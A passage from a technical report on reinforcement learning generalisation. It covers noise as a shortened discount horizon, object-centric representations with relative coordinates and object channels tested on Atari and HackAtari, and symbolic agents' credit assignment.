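5. Adding the same constant to every state's value cannot change which action is best. The best policy for the noisy game is therefore the best policy for the clean game with discount factor γ(1 − h).

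Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez (2021) prove the same equivalence in *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning*. They were studying what happens when a planner mixes uniform transitions into a model estimated from limited data.

With γ at 0.9 and the estimates of h above, the matching discount factor is about 0.87 at low noise and 0.75 at high noise. By a common rule of thumb, an agent with discount factor γ looks about 1 / (1 − γ) steps ahead, which gives 10 steps without noise, about 7 at low noise and 4 at high noise.

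The shorter horizon often doesn't change the best policy. If two routes lead to the same reward and differ only in length, the shorter one is better at any discount factor. The best policy can change when a small reward nearby competes with a larger one further away. Suppose the agent can have 10 points now or 20 points five steps later. With γ at 0.9 and no noise, the later reward is worth 20 × 0.9⁵, or 11.8 points, so the agent should wait. With noise, a jump may well carry the agent away before it gets the 20 points. This lowers the value of the later reward to about 9.7 points at low noise and 4.7 at high noise, so in both cases the agent should take the 10 points.

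This is an idealisation of the noise in the paper, which differs from it in several ways:

- The paper's noise isn't perfectly uniform, because each next state gets its own random number. In a game with 400 states at high noise, this unevenness would typically change an action's value by only about 1% of the standard deviation of the state values. If the program redraws the noise before each game, the agent also has no lasting pattern to learn.
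- The games end. A jump can't rescue a player who has already lost, so the constant c applies only while the game continues, and the best policy may put more or less weight on staying alive.
- In Bono's thesis, the transition function covers the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts but not the food. A jump moves the characters without restoring eaten pellets, so its value depends on how much food is left.
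- The reported scores are total points without discounting, whereas the derivation concerns discounted values.

The derivation therefore shows why training without noise could work well for this kind of noise, but it does not prove that the best policies with and without noise are the same in Bono and colleagues' games.

### Why the noise makes learning harder

Uniform noise may leave the ranking of two actions unchanged but still make it hard to learn. Suppose one action leads to a state worth 100 points and another to a state worth 90. With a discount factor of 0.9, the actions are worth 90 and 81. Now suppose that, whichever action the agent takes, noise sends it to a random state one time in six, and that these random states are worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 100. The actions are then worth 75 and 67.5, so the first is still better.

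With a learning rate α of 0.05, each update shifts the agent's estimate a twentieth of the way towards the latest outcome. If outcomes vary, the estimate never settles, and its long-run standard deviation is √(α / (2 − α)) times that of the outcomes, or 0.16 times here. The outcomes have a standard deviation of about 50 points, so each estimate fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 8, more than the 7.5 points that separate the moves. As a result, the agent ranks the wrong move first about a quarter of the time. Without noise, the estimates settle at 90 and 81, and the agent ranks the moves correctly.

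This example treats the values of the next states as known. In a real game, the agent also has to learn those values from equally noisy outcomes, and errors in one state's value pass to the states before it.

With enough training and a learning rate that falls over time, a noise-trained agent could overcome this problem, and the clean-trained agent would then lose its lead. Bono and colleagues report that the lead lasted until the scores levelled off at 1,000 episodes. But they list a single learning rate, and with a fixed rate, scores can level off while the estimates are still fluctuating around the right values. Longer training with a falling rate would show whether the lead is temporary.

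The equivalence also suggests that a designer who knows h can avoid the problem by training the agent in the clean game with discount factor γ(1 − h). In the idealised case, the agent then learns the right policy for the noisy game without learning from any random jumps. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) shows that, for several learning methods, lowering the discount factor also has the same effect as adding a term that discourages overfitting, which can improve performance when data are limited. Noisy training shortens the agent's horizon in the same way, but the agent has to learn from noisy outcomes.

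### Easy to learn in, or similar to the test

An environment can be useful for training because it is easy to learn in or because it resembles the test, and these two qualities can conflict. Write π*D and π*N for the best possible policies in the clean and the noisy environment. Adding and subtracting their scores in the noisy environment splits the transfer gap into three parts:

transfer gap = mismatch + learning loss of πD − learning loss of πN

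- The mismatch is J(π*N, N) − J(π*D, N), the points lost by learning the best policy for the wrong environment.
- The learning loss of πD is J(π*D, N) − J(πD, N), the points lost because the clean-trained agent did not fully learn its own best policy.
- The learning loss of πN is J(π*N, N) − J(πN, N), the same shortfall for the noise-trained agent.

Suppose that in the noisy game, the best policy for that game scores 60 and the best policy for the clean game scores 58. The clean-trained agent scores 57, 1 point below the best clean-game policy, and the noise-trained agent scores 52, 8 points below the best noisy-game policy. The transfer gap is 2 + 1 − 8 = −5. If more training cut the noise-trained agent's loss from 8 points to 1, the gap would be +2.

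Training without noise gives the better agent when the noise-trained agent's learning loss is larger than the other two parts combined. This result, the Indoor-Training Effect, is most likely when the noise barely changes the best policy but makes learning much harder, and when training time is short. Exploration affects both learning losses.

A training environment that suits the agent can also limit its test performance. *DRED* (2024) gives an example from Miner, a Procgen game, in which a program chose some training levels more often than others. The agents learned those levels about as well as other agents learned a uniform selection. But their test scores stopped improving, even when the number of training levels increased, because the program's selection no longer resembled the test levels. Here the layouts changed rather than the transition probabilities, but there is the same conflict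 between suiting the agent and resembling the test.

Nobody can yet reliably design an environment that is easier than the test and still teaches the right policy. In a talk about their paper, Bono and Madan (2025) call this future work. One difficulty is that the mismatch depends on the test noise, which the designer may not know.

### Noise that makes particular actions dangerous

Uniform noise is unusual in that a jump from beside a ghost is as likely to end well as one from an empty corner, so the agent can't reduce its risk by avoiding certain squares or moves. This is why the value of a jump is outside the maximum in the derivation.

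Most physical disturbances don't work that way. A slip on ice moves the agent to a neighbouring square, so it matters whether that square is a hole. If K(s′ | s, a) is the probability that a disturbance leads from s to s′ after action a, the value of a disturbance is

Σ K(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over all next states s′

This can differ between actions, so it has to stay inside the maximum over actions. Lowering the discount factor doesn't reproduce it. In the cliff task, an agent trained without noise takes the shorter path along the edge at any discount factor. If slips are common in the test environment, an agent trained with noise would do worse than this one only if it had learned very badly.

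Rathnam and colleagues compared several ways of adding randomness to a planner's model. One method mixes in equally likely transitions to every state. Another assumes that the agent will sometimes take a random action instead of the chosen one, so the planner takes account of the drop beside the path. They expected a similar difference between these methods, with random actions working better where mistakes are catastrophic. Their cliff-walk experiment confirmed this when the data came from random behaviour, but the ranking reversed when some of the data came from the best policy.

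The kind of noise also mattered for the walking robot that Zhao and colleagues tested. Training without noise hurt its performance about ten times as much when the test noise affected its motor commands as when it changed physical properties.

Bono and colleagues also tried less artificial changes. According to MIT News, clean-trained agents still did better when ghosts moved normally but were more likely to go up and down than left and right. Such ghosts make some squares more dangerous than others, so the effect may not be limited to uniform jumps. But Pac-Man's own moves still worked every time, and the agents had already learned to keep their distance from ghosts that moved randomly in training. An agent trained in a fully deterministic game would not have had that practice.

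## Describing objects by type and relative position

An agent trained on one layout can handle others only if it assumes that a hole behaves the same way everywhere. A designer can build in this assumption by changing how the agent represents its observations.

In *Frozen Lake*, the agent's Q-table has one set of values for each numbered square. Three squares on the 4×4 map have a hole immediately to the right, and the agent has to learn separately what happens when it steps right from each. On a new map, those values may be wrong. If the table instead has an entry for "hole one square to the right", what the agent learns on one square applies to all three, and to any other map with the same rules.

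This entry combines the object's type with its relative coordinates, which are its offset from the agent or another chosen object. A new layout described this way is mostly a new combination of local situations the agent has already encountered.

The idea is older than deep reinforcement learning. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) trace it to relational reinforcement learning, which, from around 2001, described states in logical statements such as "block A is on block B", so that a rule about blocks applied to any block. Object-oriented Markov decision processes followed in 2008 and described the transition function as a set of interactions between objects. These methods usually relied on people to supply the objects and the vocabulary.

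### From pixels to pairs of objects

Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan (2016), in *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*, tried to extract the objects from the pixels instead. In their game, the player is a plus sign that moves up, down, left or right among stationary crosses and circles. The player gains 1 point for touching a cross and loses 1 for touching a circle, and the touched object then disappears.

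The game has four variants, two with only circles and two with both kinds of object. In each pair, one variant places the objects on the same grid in every game, and the other places them at random at the start of each game. The paper's abstract calls the random variants "stochastic", but only the layout is random.

The agent turns each screen into an action in six steps:

1. **Find the objects.** An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, has already trained on 5,000 scenes with objects scattered at random. The places where it responds most strongly mark the objects.
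2. **Sort them into types.** The program compares the network's response at each object with its responses to known types. If none is close enough, it creates a new type. Nobody tells it which objects are crosses, but a person sets the threshold for "close enough".
3. **Track them.** The program scores how likely it is that an object in one frame is the same as an object in the next, using the formula below.
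4. **Record relative positions.** For each pair of objects within a set distance of each other, it records their types, their relative position and how these have changed since the previous frame. It ignores pairs that are further apart.
5. **Learn one Q-function per pair of types.** The table for "player and circle" is separate from the table for "player and cross".
6. **Choose an action.** The agent looks up every pair in range, adds the Q-values for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. In training it takes a random action 10% of the time.

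The tracking score in step 3 is

L = w₁ / (1 + d) + w₂T + w₃ / (1 + ΔN)

Here d is the distance between the two detections, T is the learned probability that an object of the first type turns into one of the second, and ΔN is the difference between their numbers of neighbours. Garnelo and colleagues set the weights by hand. An extra type, "non-existent", lets the program record that an object has appeared or disappeared.

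Step 5 uses the ordinary Q-learning update, except that the state is now a relation between two objects, not a whole screen.

To see how the sum in step 6 works, suppose a cross is two squares to the player's right, with a circle in between. Suppose also that each table holds the correct values for its own type of object, and that γ is 0.9. A cross k moves away is then worth 0.9^(k − 1).

| Move | Value from the cross | Value from the circle | Total |
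|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.90 | −1.00 | −0.10 |
| Up | 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Down | 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Left | 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 |

The agent avoids the circle even if it has never seen a cross behind one, because it has encountered each object separately. However, choosing actions by the sum doesn't guarantee that the agent will get around the circle. If it steps up, moving right and moving back down both have a total of 0.81, so it could go back and forth beside the circle indefinitely.

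The example also assumes that each table learns only from its own kind of object. But the update as written gives the same reward to every pair in range. A later agent addresses this by assigning reward on contact.

An agent that describes objects by type and relative position needs much less experience. On a board of 10 by 10 squares, there are about 10²⁶ ways to place ten crosses and ten circles. If the agent considers offsets of up to three squares in each direction, there are only 48 possible offsets, so with four actions each table has 192 entries. A few games on a single layout can cover most of them.

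### Trained on a grid, tested on random layouts

Garnelo and colleagues trained 20 copies of their agent separately, each for up to 1,000 epochs of 100 steps, and tested each copy on ten games. They compared the agent with DQN, which learned from the screen images. In the two variants with both kinds of object, they measured the percentage of collected objects that were crosses. An agent that collects objects indiscriminately should score about 50%.

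| Agent | Trained and tested on the grid | Trained on the grid, tested on random layouts | Trained and tested on random layouts | Performance drop | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | about 100% | about 50% | about 50% | about 50 points | about 0 |
| Symbolic agent | about 70% | about 70% | about 70% | about 0 | about 0 |

DQN reached 100% on the grid within a few hundred epochs by learning to move diagonally downwards, a route that passes only through crosses and can be followed with a fixed sequence of moves. The same agent did no better than chance on random layouts. The symbolic agent never played the grid perfectly, but it kept its success rate when the layout changed. Garnelo and colleagues note that it did slightly worse than an agent trained on random layouts, so its transfer gap was small but probably not zero.

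Both agents have a transfer gap of about zero, the symbolic agent because what it learned on the grid also works on random layouts, and DQN because it learned nothing useful for random layouts from either kind of training. DQN's large performance drop therefore isn't evidence that training on the fixed grid caused it, since training on random layouts would not have helped within 1,000 epochs.

More training might change this result. A thousand epochs is only 100,000 steps, the same limit as in the Atari-100K benchmark. Garnelo and colleagues suspect that DQN would eventually learn the random game by training on it, but would never learn it by training on the grid. If they are right, DQN's transfer gap would grow with training time. They did not run the experiment long enough to test this.

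The symbolic agent had an advantage in this comparison because its autoencoder was trained on 5,000 random layouts, the equivalent of 50 epochs of frames, before the agent began learning its policy from the grid alone. The autoencoder's training data didn't include rewards or actions. This advantage can't explain the whole difference, because DQN also failed when it trained on random layouts throughout.

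The percentage measure also leaves out how many objects an agent collects. An agent that collects only one cross gets 100%, and one that collects ten crosses and nine circles gets 53%, but both score 1 point. If a share p of N collected objects are crosses, the score is N(2p − 1). An agent that collects 20 objects at 70% therefore scores 8 points, more than one that collects five crosses and no circles. A diagonal walk from the middle of the screen soon reaches the edge, so DQN may have scored modestly on the grid despite its perfect percentage.

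Garnelo and colleagues chose the percentage because the score can be low even when the agent treats every object correctly. The agent sees only nearby objects and can get stuck in a spot surrounded by circles. Still, 70% means that three of every ten objects it touched were circles. The experiment is good evidence that a policy based on types and offsets can transfer to a new layout in a very simple game, but weaker evidence that the policy was a good one.

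### Relative coordinates in Atari games

Many later agents work from lists of objects but give each object's position in absolute coordinates, measured from a corner of the screen. Derstroff and colleagues tested the effect of switching to relative coordinates while keeping the rest of the agent the same. They call their version ORCA, for "object-relative coordinates fixed to anchor". The program measures all offsets from the anchor object, which in the Atari games is the player's character.

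Each object comes with its type, its position p and its velocity v, the change in its position since the previous step. ORCA replaces the last two with

p̃ = p − p_anchor

ṽ = v − v_anchor

In Asterix, where the player collects objects on a set of horizontal platforms, a cauldron might be in row 1, column 5 while the player is in row 1, column 0. Later the cauldron is at (3, 9) and the player at (3, 4). The offset is (0, 5) both times, so the agent needs to learn only once that it should go right.

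The proof that the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on where the scene lies on the screen is short. Suppose every object, including the anchor, shifts by the same amount b. Then

(p + b) − (p_anchor + b) = p − p_anchor

Velocities don't change, because a constant shift cancels when one position is subtracted from the next. The policy therefore receives the same input and chooses its actions with the same probabilities. If the anchor has a direction, as a vehicle does, the program can also rotate the offsets into the anchor's frame. Rotating the whole scene then doesn't change the policy's input either.

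Describing objects by their offsets from an anchor preserves their positions relative to one another. Subtracting one object's offset from another's gives the distance between them, whichever anchor is used. The anchor's absolute position is lost, but the agent can often recover it from objects that never move.

This proof applies only when the entire scene shifts. If the objects move relative to one another, they produce a new set of offsets, and the proof doesn't constrain how the policy responds. Garnelo and colleagues' agent handles such cases by storing each pair separately and adding the results. An agent that feeds all the offsets into one neural network has to learn a similar decomposition.

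Derstroff and colleagues tested two kinds of network on object descriptions, each with relative and with absolute coordinates. The first is a transformer, which compares every object with every other and accepts any number of objects in any order. They call this agent ORBiT when it uses relative coordinates and OCT when it uses absolute ones. The second is a simpler network that takes the objects as one fixed-length list. A fifth agent learned from pixels. They trained all five agents with PPO on 13 Atari games for 10 million steps, with five runs per game.

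The table gives each agent's human-normalised score, which is its lead over random play divided by a human's, so 1 is human level. The figures are interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of results. The last two columns show how much of its score each agent lost in zero-shot tests.

| Agent | Input | Human-normalised score | Loss on shifted screens | Loss on HackAtari variants |
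|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORBiT (transformer) | Relative coordinates | 1.10 | 1% | 4% |
| OCT (transformer) | Absolute coordinates | 0.54 | 50% | 30% |
| Simple network | Relative coordinates | 0.77 | 5% | 7% |
| Simple network | Absolute coordinates | 0.62 | 44% | 62% |
| Pixel agent | Screen images | 0.69 | 88% | 7% |

Relative coordinates doubled the transformer's score, from 0.54 to 1.10, and raised the simple network's from 0.62 to 0.77. With absolute coordinates, both object-based agents did worse than the pixel agent, so giving an agent the exact position of every object is not enough by itself to improve on pixel input.

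The average across games overstates how well ORBiT did in most of them. Its mean score was higher than the pixel agent's in only four of the 13 games (Asterix, Breakout, Gopher and Tennis) and lower in eight. In Asterix, ORBiT averaged about 214,000 points, against 11,000 for OCT and 2,800 for the pixel agent. ORBiT outscored OCT in 11 games, but by no more than about 3% in three of them. In Pong it did worse, scoring 13 to OCT's 18, perhaps because absolute position matters there.

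### Shifted screens and modified games

The shifted-screen test moved the game's picture within its empty border, or added the same offset to every object's coordinates. The game itself didn't change, so a person would barely notice. OCT lost half its score, and the pixel agent lost nearly all of its own. ORBiT's score changed by 1%, but this is variation between episodes, because its input was identical before and after the shift. The test confirms the proof and shows how heavily the other agents relied on absolute position.

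HackAtari is a suite of modified Atari games, most of them easier than the originals. Some modifications change only how the game looks, while others change its layout or rules. Pixel-based agents often fail on the modified games, whichever algorithm was used to train them. Agents that work from objects generally adapt better, though not as well as people. In Derstroff and colleagues' tests, however, both object-based agents with absolute coordinates lost a far larger share of their scores than the pixel agent did. Only relative coordinates reduced the object-based agents' losses to the pixel agent's level.

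Derstroff and colleagues used one HackAtari modification for each of ten games. The results vary far more from game to game than you would expect from the averages. The next table shows the mean scores in each game's original and modified versions.

| Game and modification | ORBiT | OCT | Pixel agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent hidden | 13 → 14 | 18 → −20 | 17 → 17 |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 32 → 32 | 31 → 8 | 32 → 32 |
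| Frostbite, ice floes in new places | 261 → 215 | 258 → 118 | 285 → 46 |
| Kangaroo, random starting position | 3,526 → 3,406 | 4,946 → 4,828 | 6,188 → 6,006 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different level | 2,449 → 214 | 217 → 413 | 3,907 → 466 |

Frostbite is the clearest success for relative coordinates on a changed layout. When the ice floes moved, ORBiT lost 18% of its score, OCT lost 54% and the pixel agent lost 84%. But in Ms. Pac-Man, ORBiT lost 91% on a different level, about as much as the pixel agent. The interquartile mean does not reflect this drop because it leaves out the worst quarter of results. OCT gained points on the new level, but only because it had learned so little in the original game.

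Kangaroo is the only one of the ten variants whose name indicates a random starting position, so it is the closest match to layout randomness. All three agents in the table lost less than 4% on it. Varying the start was apparently too easy a test to reveal a difference between absolute and relative coordinates.

Percentage losses also don't show which agent plays the modified game best. The pixel agent scored higher than ORBiT in six of the ten variants and lower in three. The HackAtari test didn't include Asterix, Gopher and Tennis, three of the four games in which ORBiT beat the pixel agent. Since nobody trained agents directly on the ten variants for this comparison, the results show performance drops but not transfer gaps.

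All of these agents trained with random transitions. Derstroff and colleagues list a repeat probability of 0.25 for their Atari games, the standard setting for sticky actions, and give no separate setting for testing. No agent could therefore have succeeded by memorising a fixed sequence of moves. The experiment tests how agents trained with some randomness cope with changes to layouts, appearance and rules, not how they cope with a move from deterministic to random transitions.

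### The choice of anchor

The benefit of relative coordinates depends on choosing the right anchor. To test this, Derstroff and colleagues built Tag, a simple game in which the player moves around a square arena trying to catch a fleeing target. The arena also contains two stationary landmarks and five distractors, which move like the target but give no reward when caught. After every catch, the target and distractors move to new random positions.

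| Anchor | Catches by ORBiT in 500 steps |
|---|---|
| Player | 22.4 |
| Target | 20.7 |
| Landmark | 1.4 |
| Distractor | 0.7 |
| None (absolute coordinates, OCT) | 1.8 |

The landmark result is the most informative. Measuring positions from a fixed landmark satisfies the invariance proof as well as measuring them from the player does, because the landmark moves with the rest of the scene when everything shifts. But in normal play the landmark stays still, so offsets from it are absolute coordinates with a different origin, and they worked no better than absolute coordinates. Invariance to shifted screens therefore doesn't explain why an agent plays well. The player and target anchors help because they give the network direct access to the offset between player and target, which is the relation that matters for the decision.

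ORBiT also worked when the number of objects changed. After training with five distractors, it made between 21.9 and 22.5 catches when tested with zero, one or ten. The simple network can't process ten distractors because its input list has a fixed length.

Derstroff and colleagues choose the anchor by hand for each game. In table football, where the agent controls eleven figures, they used the ball, and ORBiT beat OCT by 49,927 goals to 73. They leave learning to pick an anchor, or combining several, to future work. They also didn't test a graph with an edge between every pair of objects, which would need no anchor and give the same protection against shifts. The number of pairs in such a graph grows with the square of the number of objects (20 objects make 190 pairs).

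### Object channels

Another approach keeps objects at their absolute positions on the screen but separates them by type. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced this as "object channels". The method adds a channel for each detected object to the red, green and blue channels of a colour image, then gives the whole stack to an ordinary image-processing network. *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that giving simple object representations to the Rainbow agent greatly improved its score in Frostbite.

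In *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2026) gave agents object channels, which are grids of zeros and ones that each show where one kind of object is. On a range of modified Atari games, these agents transferred substantially better than agents given only pixels, and they played the original games about as well. Agents given both the channels and the raw pixels were also more robust than agents given only pixels, and needed less training.

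An earlier preprint by the same six researchers, *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025), gives detailed results for Pong. The computer opponent always follows the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) explains that an agent can therefore position its own paddle by watching the opponent's and ignoring the ball. This shortcut works perfectly in training. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues tested for it with an invisible opponent and a "lazy" one, which stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent. Scores range from −21 to 21.

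| Input | Ordinary Pong | Lazy opponent | Hidden opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 21 | −4.4 | not reported |
| Pixels with the background removed | 21 | 20.0 | 21 |
| One channel per object type | 21 | 12.4 | 21 |
| List of objects in absolute coordinates | 21 | −21.0 | −20.9 |

All four agents had perfect scores in training, but their scores against the lazy opponent differed by up to 41 points. The agent that received a list of objects lost every point, even though its input was the most structured. Keeping the objects in an image worked much better. Blüml and colleagues suggest that image-processing networks favour relations between nearby objects, such as the ball and the agent's paddle when the ball bounces off it.

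According to Blüml and colleagues, earlier work found that pixel agents trained directly on these Pong variants played as well as agents in the ordinary game. The modified game is therefore no harder, so the pixel agent's transfer gap with the lazy opponent is roughly the same as its performance drop, about 25 points. Nearly all of that loss comes from what the agent learned in training.

Derstroff and colleagues' results with a hidden opponent fit this pattern. OCT's average score fell from 18 to −20, while ORBiT scored about the same as in the ordinary game, so relative coordinates seem to have prevented the shortcut in a list-based agent. The invariance proof doesn't predict this result, because hiding an object isn't a shift. The paper's pixel agent also kept its score, but a lazy opponent might have exposed a shortcut, because its paddle would give a misleading cue instead of none.

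Removing information can also make transfer worse. In River Raid, the player flies a plane along a winding river. Blüml and colleagues removed the river from the image, leaving only the objects. Their report that performance didn't suffer holds for the ordinary game, where all the agents scored about 8,000 points. But in a variant with a differently shaped river, the agents that could see only objects dropped more than 60%, to between 2,700 and 2,950 points. The pixel agent, which could see the banks, dropped 15%, to about 6,700.

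The agent probably memorised the route, since River Raid's river takes the same course in every game and can be learned without seeing the banks. A list of objects that omits part of the layout can therefore make an agent more dependent on that layout staying fixed, because the agent can do well only by memorising it.

Object channels help less when the rules change. In the preprint, changing how the cars behave in Freeway caused a large drop in performance. Blüml and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents had relied on predictable movement. The channels' benefits also varied from game to game.

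### Learning what "left of" means

Which relation between two objects matters depends on the game, so their coordinates alone don't determine it. In Kangaroo, where the player climbs ladders between platforms, being left of a ladder is a reason to walk right only if the player is on the same platform as the ladder. In Seaquest, a diver can be to the submarine's right at any depth. In Skiing, the player has to start turning before reaching a flag, so the relation depends on how far ahead the flag is.

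Systems that combine neural networks with logical rules usually need an expert to define such relations for each game. Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, let the agent learn them. A small neural network for each relation takes the relative position

((x₁ − x₂) / W, (y₁ − y₂) / H)

where W and H are the width and height of the scene, and returns a number from 0 to 1 for how true the relation is. Rules such as "if the player is left of a ladder, go right" then use these numbers to choose an action.

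Reward alone doesn't define "left", so the agent could learn "left" and "right" the wrong way round. Shindo and colleagues therefore asked a large language model to write a rough definition of each relation as a short program. Training penalizes the agent for departing from that definition. The penalty can shrink over time, so that the agent gradually relies more on its experience in the game.

They first trained the rule-based part of the agent without enemies. The table gives average scores in Kangaroo at this stage.

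| Source of the relations | Score in Kangaroo without enemies |
|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 3,683 |
| GRAIL, starting from Claude's definitions | 3,625 |
| GRAIL, starting from GPT-4o's definitions | 3,540 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 |
| GPT-4o's definitions, unchanged | 1,112 |
| Claude's definitions, unchanged | 910 |
| No relations (neural network only) | 1,045 |

GRAIL nearly matched the expert, but it needed both the language model's definitions and the reward to do so. In the full games, with enemies, the results were mixed. GRAIL had the highest score in Kangaroo, 8,155, but reached the top of the screen only 0.79 times per episode, compared with 3.48 for the version with expert definitions. In Seaquest, it was the only agent that ever rescued all six divers, though it didn't have the highest score.

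Some of the learned relations were wrong. In several Kangaroo runs, "left of the ladder" was also true for a ladder on another platform, and "on the ladder" was biased towards the top platform, where the reward is largest. Such mistakes can do little harm while the platforms stay in place, but they would probably matter more in a new layout, which GRAIL's tests did not include. An agent that receives relative positions as input can therefore still learn relations that don't hold everywhere.

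### What the designer still supplies

Most of the recent Atari agents described here did not have to detect objects. ORBiT and GRAIL get them from OCAtari, a program that reads their positions directly from the game's memory. *See, Symbolize, Act* (2026), which tests image-and-language models on Atari games, notes that this method makes no detection errors and treats results obtained with it as the upper limit for any real detector. Derstroff and colleagues acknowledge that they assume perfect detection and that others need to study the effect of errors.

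Detection errors could be especially harmful with relative coordinates, because every offset is measured from the anchor. If a detector misplaces the anchor by five pixels, every offset is wrong, and if it fails to detect the anchor, no offsets can be computed. Misplacing another object affects only that object's offset. With absolute coordinates, an error in one object's position doesn't affect the others.

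Garnelo and colleagues' agent found its own objects, but only three simple shapes on a plain background. In *Abstraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shanahan and Mitchell (2022) argue that dividing a scene into objects is part of an intelligent agent's task, because the best division depends on which past situations the agent is comparing with the present one. A separate module that divides the scene in advance can't take that comparison into account.

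They also describe existing systems' transfer as "severely limited". In one of their examples, food rests on a pillar out of reach, and the player has to push a box into the pillar to knock the food down. Of the children aged six to ten, 42% succeeded, while none of the AI agents did. The agents' programmers had the same kinds of objects available for training, so the agents lacked a way to combine them.

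| Agent | Who finds the objects | What else people choose |
|---|---|---|
| Garnelo and colleagues' agent | A network trained on random scenes | Distance limit, thresholds, tracking weights |
| ORBiT | A program that reads the game's memory | The anchor |
| GRAIL | The same program | The list of relations (language models write the rules) |

Each of these choices is an assumption about the test environment. The distance limit, for example, makes learning fast because the agent has few situations to learn, but Garnelo and colleagues point out that it can also lock the agent into a policy that is good locally and poor overall. If the only crosses lie beyond the limit, the agent has no reason to walk towards them.

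A good score on a modified game measures general robustness but doesn't reveal why the agent succeeded or which assumptions about the game it has learned. *JAXtari* (2026), a new version of Atari-style games that researchers can easily edit, makes this criticism of several methods, including the 2026 study of object channels. The lazy opponent in Pong is more informative than most modifications because it specifically breaks the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball.

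### Relative positions and random transitions

Relative coordinates should help somewhat when transitions are random, because they let the agent apply what it learned in one part of the map to similar situations elsewhere. If a slip takes it to a square it has never visited, it may still recognize the local situation, such as a hole to the right and ice everywhere else, and act sensibly right away.

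Relative coordinates don't help the agent learn how likely slips are. In training without slips, the agent learns that moving down is safe when there is a hole to its right, and a table with relative coordinates records this once for the whole board. On slippery ice, that entry is wrong for every square with a hole to its right, including those on new maps.

The published tests don't show how these two effects balance. Garnelo and colleagues changed only the layout, and Derstroff and colleagues used the same sticky actions in training and testing. Blüml and colleagues changed appearances and rules, but a lazy opponent or a stopped car behaves as predictably as an ordinary one. To measure the balance, researchers would have to train ORBiT and OCT without sticky actions, test them with sticky actions, and compare their results with those of agents trained with sticky actions.

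## Crediting reward to the object that caused it

An agent with a separate Q-table for each type of object has to decide which tables to update when it receives a reward. This is a form of credit assignment, the problem of working out which states, actions or objects are responsible for a reward. Garnelo and colleagues' agent gave the same reward to every pair of objects in range, even when the objects had not contributed to it.

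Suppose the player steps right onto a cross and gains 1 point, and a circle lies two squares to the right of where the player started. The agent also updates the circle's table with r = 1. With a learning rate of 1 and every other entry still at zero, the value of moving right when a circle is two squares to the right becomes 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. It should be 0, because the move only brings the player next to the circle. Similarly, when the player touches a circle, nearby crosses lose value.

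A fixed layout can make the error permanent. If the circle is behind the cross in every episode, the agent repeats the false update each time it takes that cross. In random layouts, the space between the player and the circle would often be empty, so a step towards the circle would earn no reward and the entry would return to 0.

### Two changes

d'Avila Garcez, Dutra and Alonso (2018), in *Towards Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Common Sense*, compare the fault to crediting a win at chess to pieces that took no part in the checkmate. They first built a simplified copy of the 2016 agent, called SRL (symbolic reinforcement learning). It receives each object's type and position directly, and records only pairs that include the player. They then made two changes to SRL and called the result SRL+CS, for "with common sense".

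The first change is to the learning update. Let s be an object's offset from the player before the move, s′ its offset afterwards, and Q the table for that type of object. If the reward r is zero, the agent applies the ordinary Q-learning update to every object, with s and s′ as the states. If r is not zero, it updates only the object it is touching, whose offset is (0, 0). This offset must be s′, since an object disappears as soon as the player reaches it.

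The second change concerns the choice of action. SRL adds up the Q-values for all the objects, as the 2016 agent did. SRL+CS first divides each one by the square of the object's distance d from the player:

chosen action = the a that maximizes Σ Q(s, a) / d², summed over all objects

The Q-values fall only slowly with distance. With γ at 0.9, the Q-value of moving towards an adjacent cross is 0.19 higher than that of moving away from it. For a cross four squares away, the difference is 0.14. The nearer cross therefore counts 1.4 times as much in SRL's sum and 22 times as much after the division. The 2016 agent handled distant objects more crudely, ignoring everything beyond a set distance.

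Neither change alters the points the game gives for each event. The first affects only which table entries a reward updates, and the second affects only how the agent combines those entries when it acts.

### One decision, with and without each change

Suppose there is a cross directly above the player, two more crosses four and five squares to the left, and a circle two squares to the right. The table for crosses is correct, and γ is 0.9. The first change corrects the value for moving right in the circle's table from 1 to 0.

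| Version | Up | Left | Right | Down | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 2.12 | 2.20 | 2.93 | 1.93 | Right |
| Credit by contact only | 2.12 | 2.20 | 1.93 | 1.93 | Left |
| Division by distance only | 1.06 | 0.88 | 1.12 | 0.87 | Right |
| Both changes | 1.06 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 | Up |

The plain total for moving up is 2.12, made up of 1 for the adjacent cross and 0.59 and 0.53 for the other two, which are then one move further away. With the division, the total is 1/1 + 0.59/16 + 0.53/25, or 1.06.

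Moving up is the right choice because the agent gains a point immediately and reaches the other crosses on the sixth and seventh moves, for a discounted total of 2.12. No plan that starts by moving left earns more than 1.73. Without the first change, the agent heads for the circle, and without the second, it skips the cross next to it.

### Six experiments

d'Avila Garcez and colleagues tested SRL+CS on their own copy of the 2016 game, in which plus and minus signs count the same as crosses and circles. A game ends when the player has collected every cross or made 100 moves. The learning rate is 1, γ is 0.9, and agents make a random move 10% of the time in training. In the first four experiments each algorithm had 10 runs of 1,000 games. Percentages in the table are the crosses' share of all the objects an agent collected.

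| Experiment | Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One cross in a random place, on grids of three sizes | Same as training | SRL+CS learned much faster than Q-learning, especially on larger grids |
| 2 | Fixed layout, eight objects of each type | Same as training | SRL+CS learned fastest and passed 90% |
| 3 | Random layouts | Same as training | Only SRL+CS learned an effective policy |
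| 4 | Fixed layout | Random layouts | SRL+CS reached nearly 100% |
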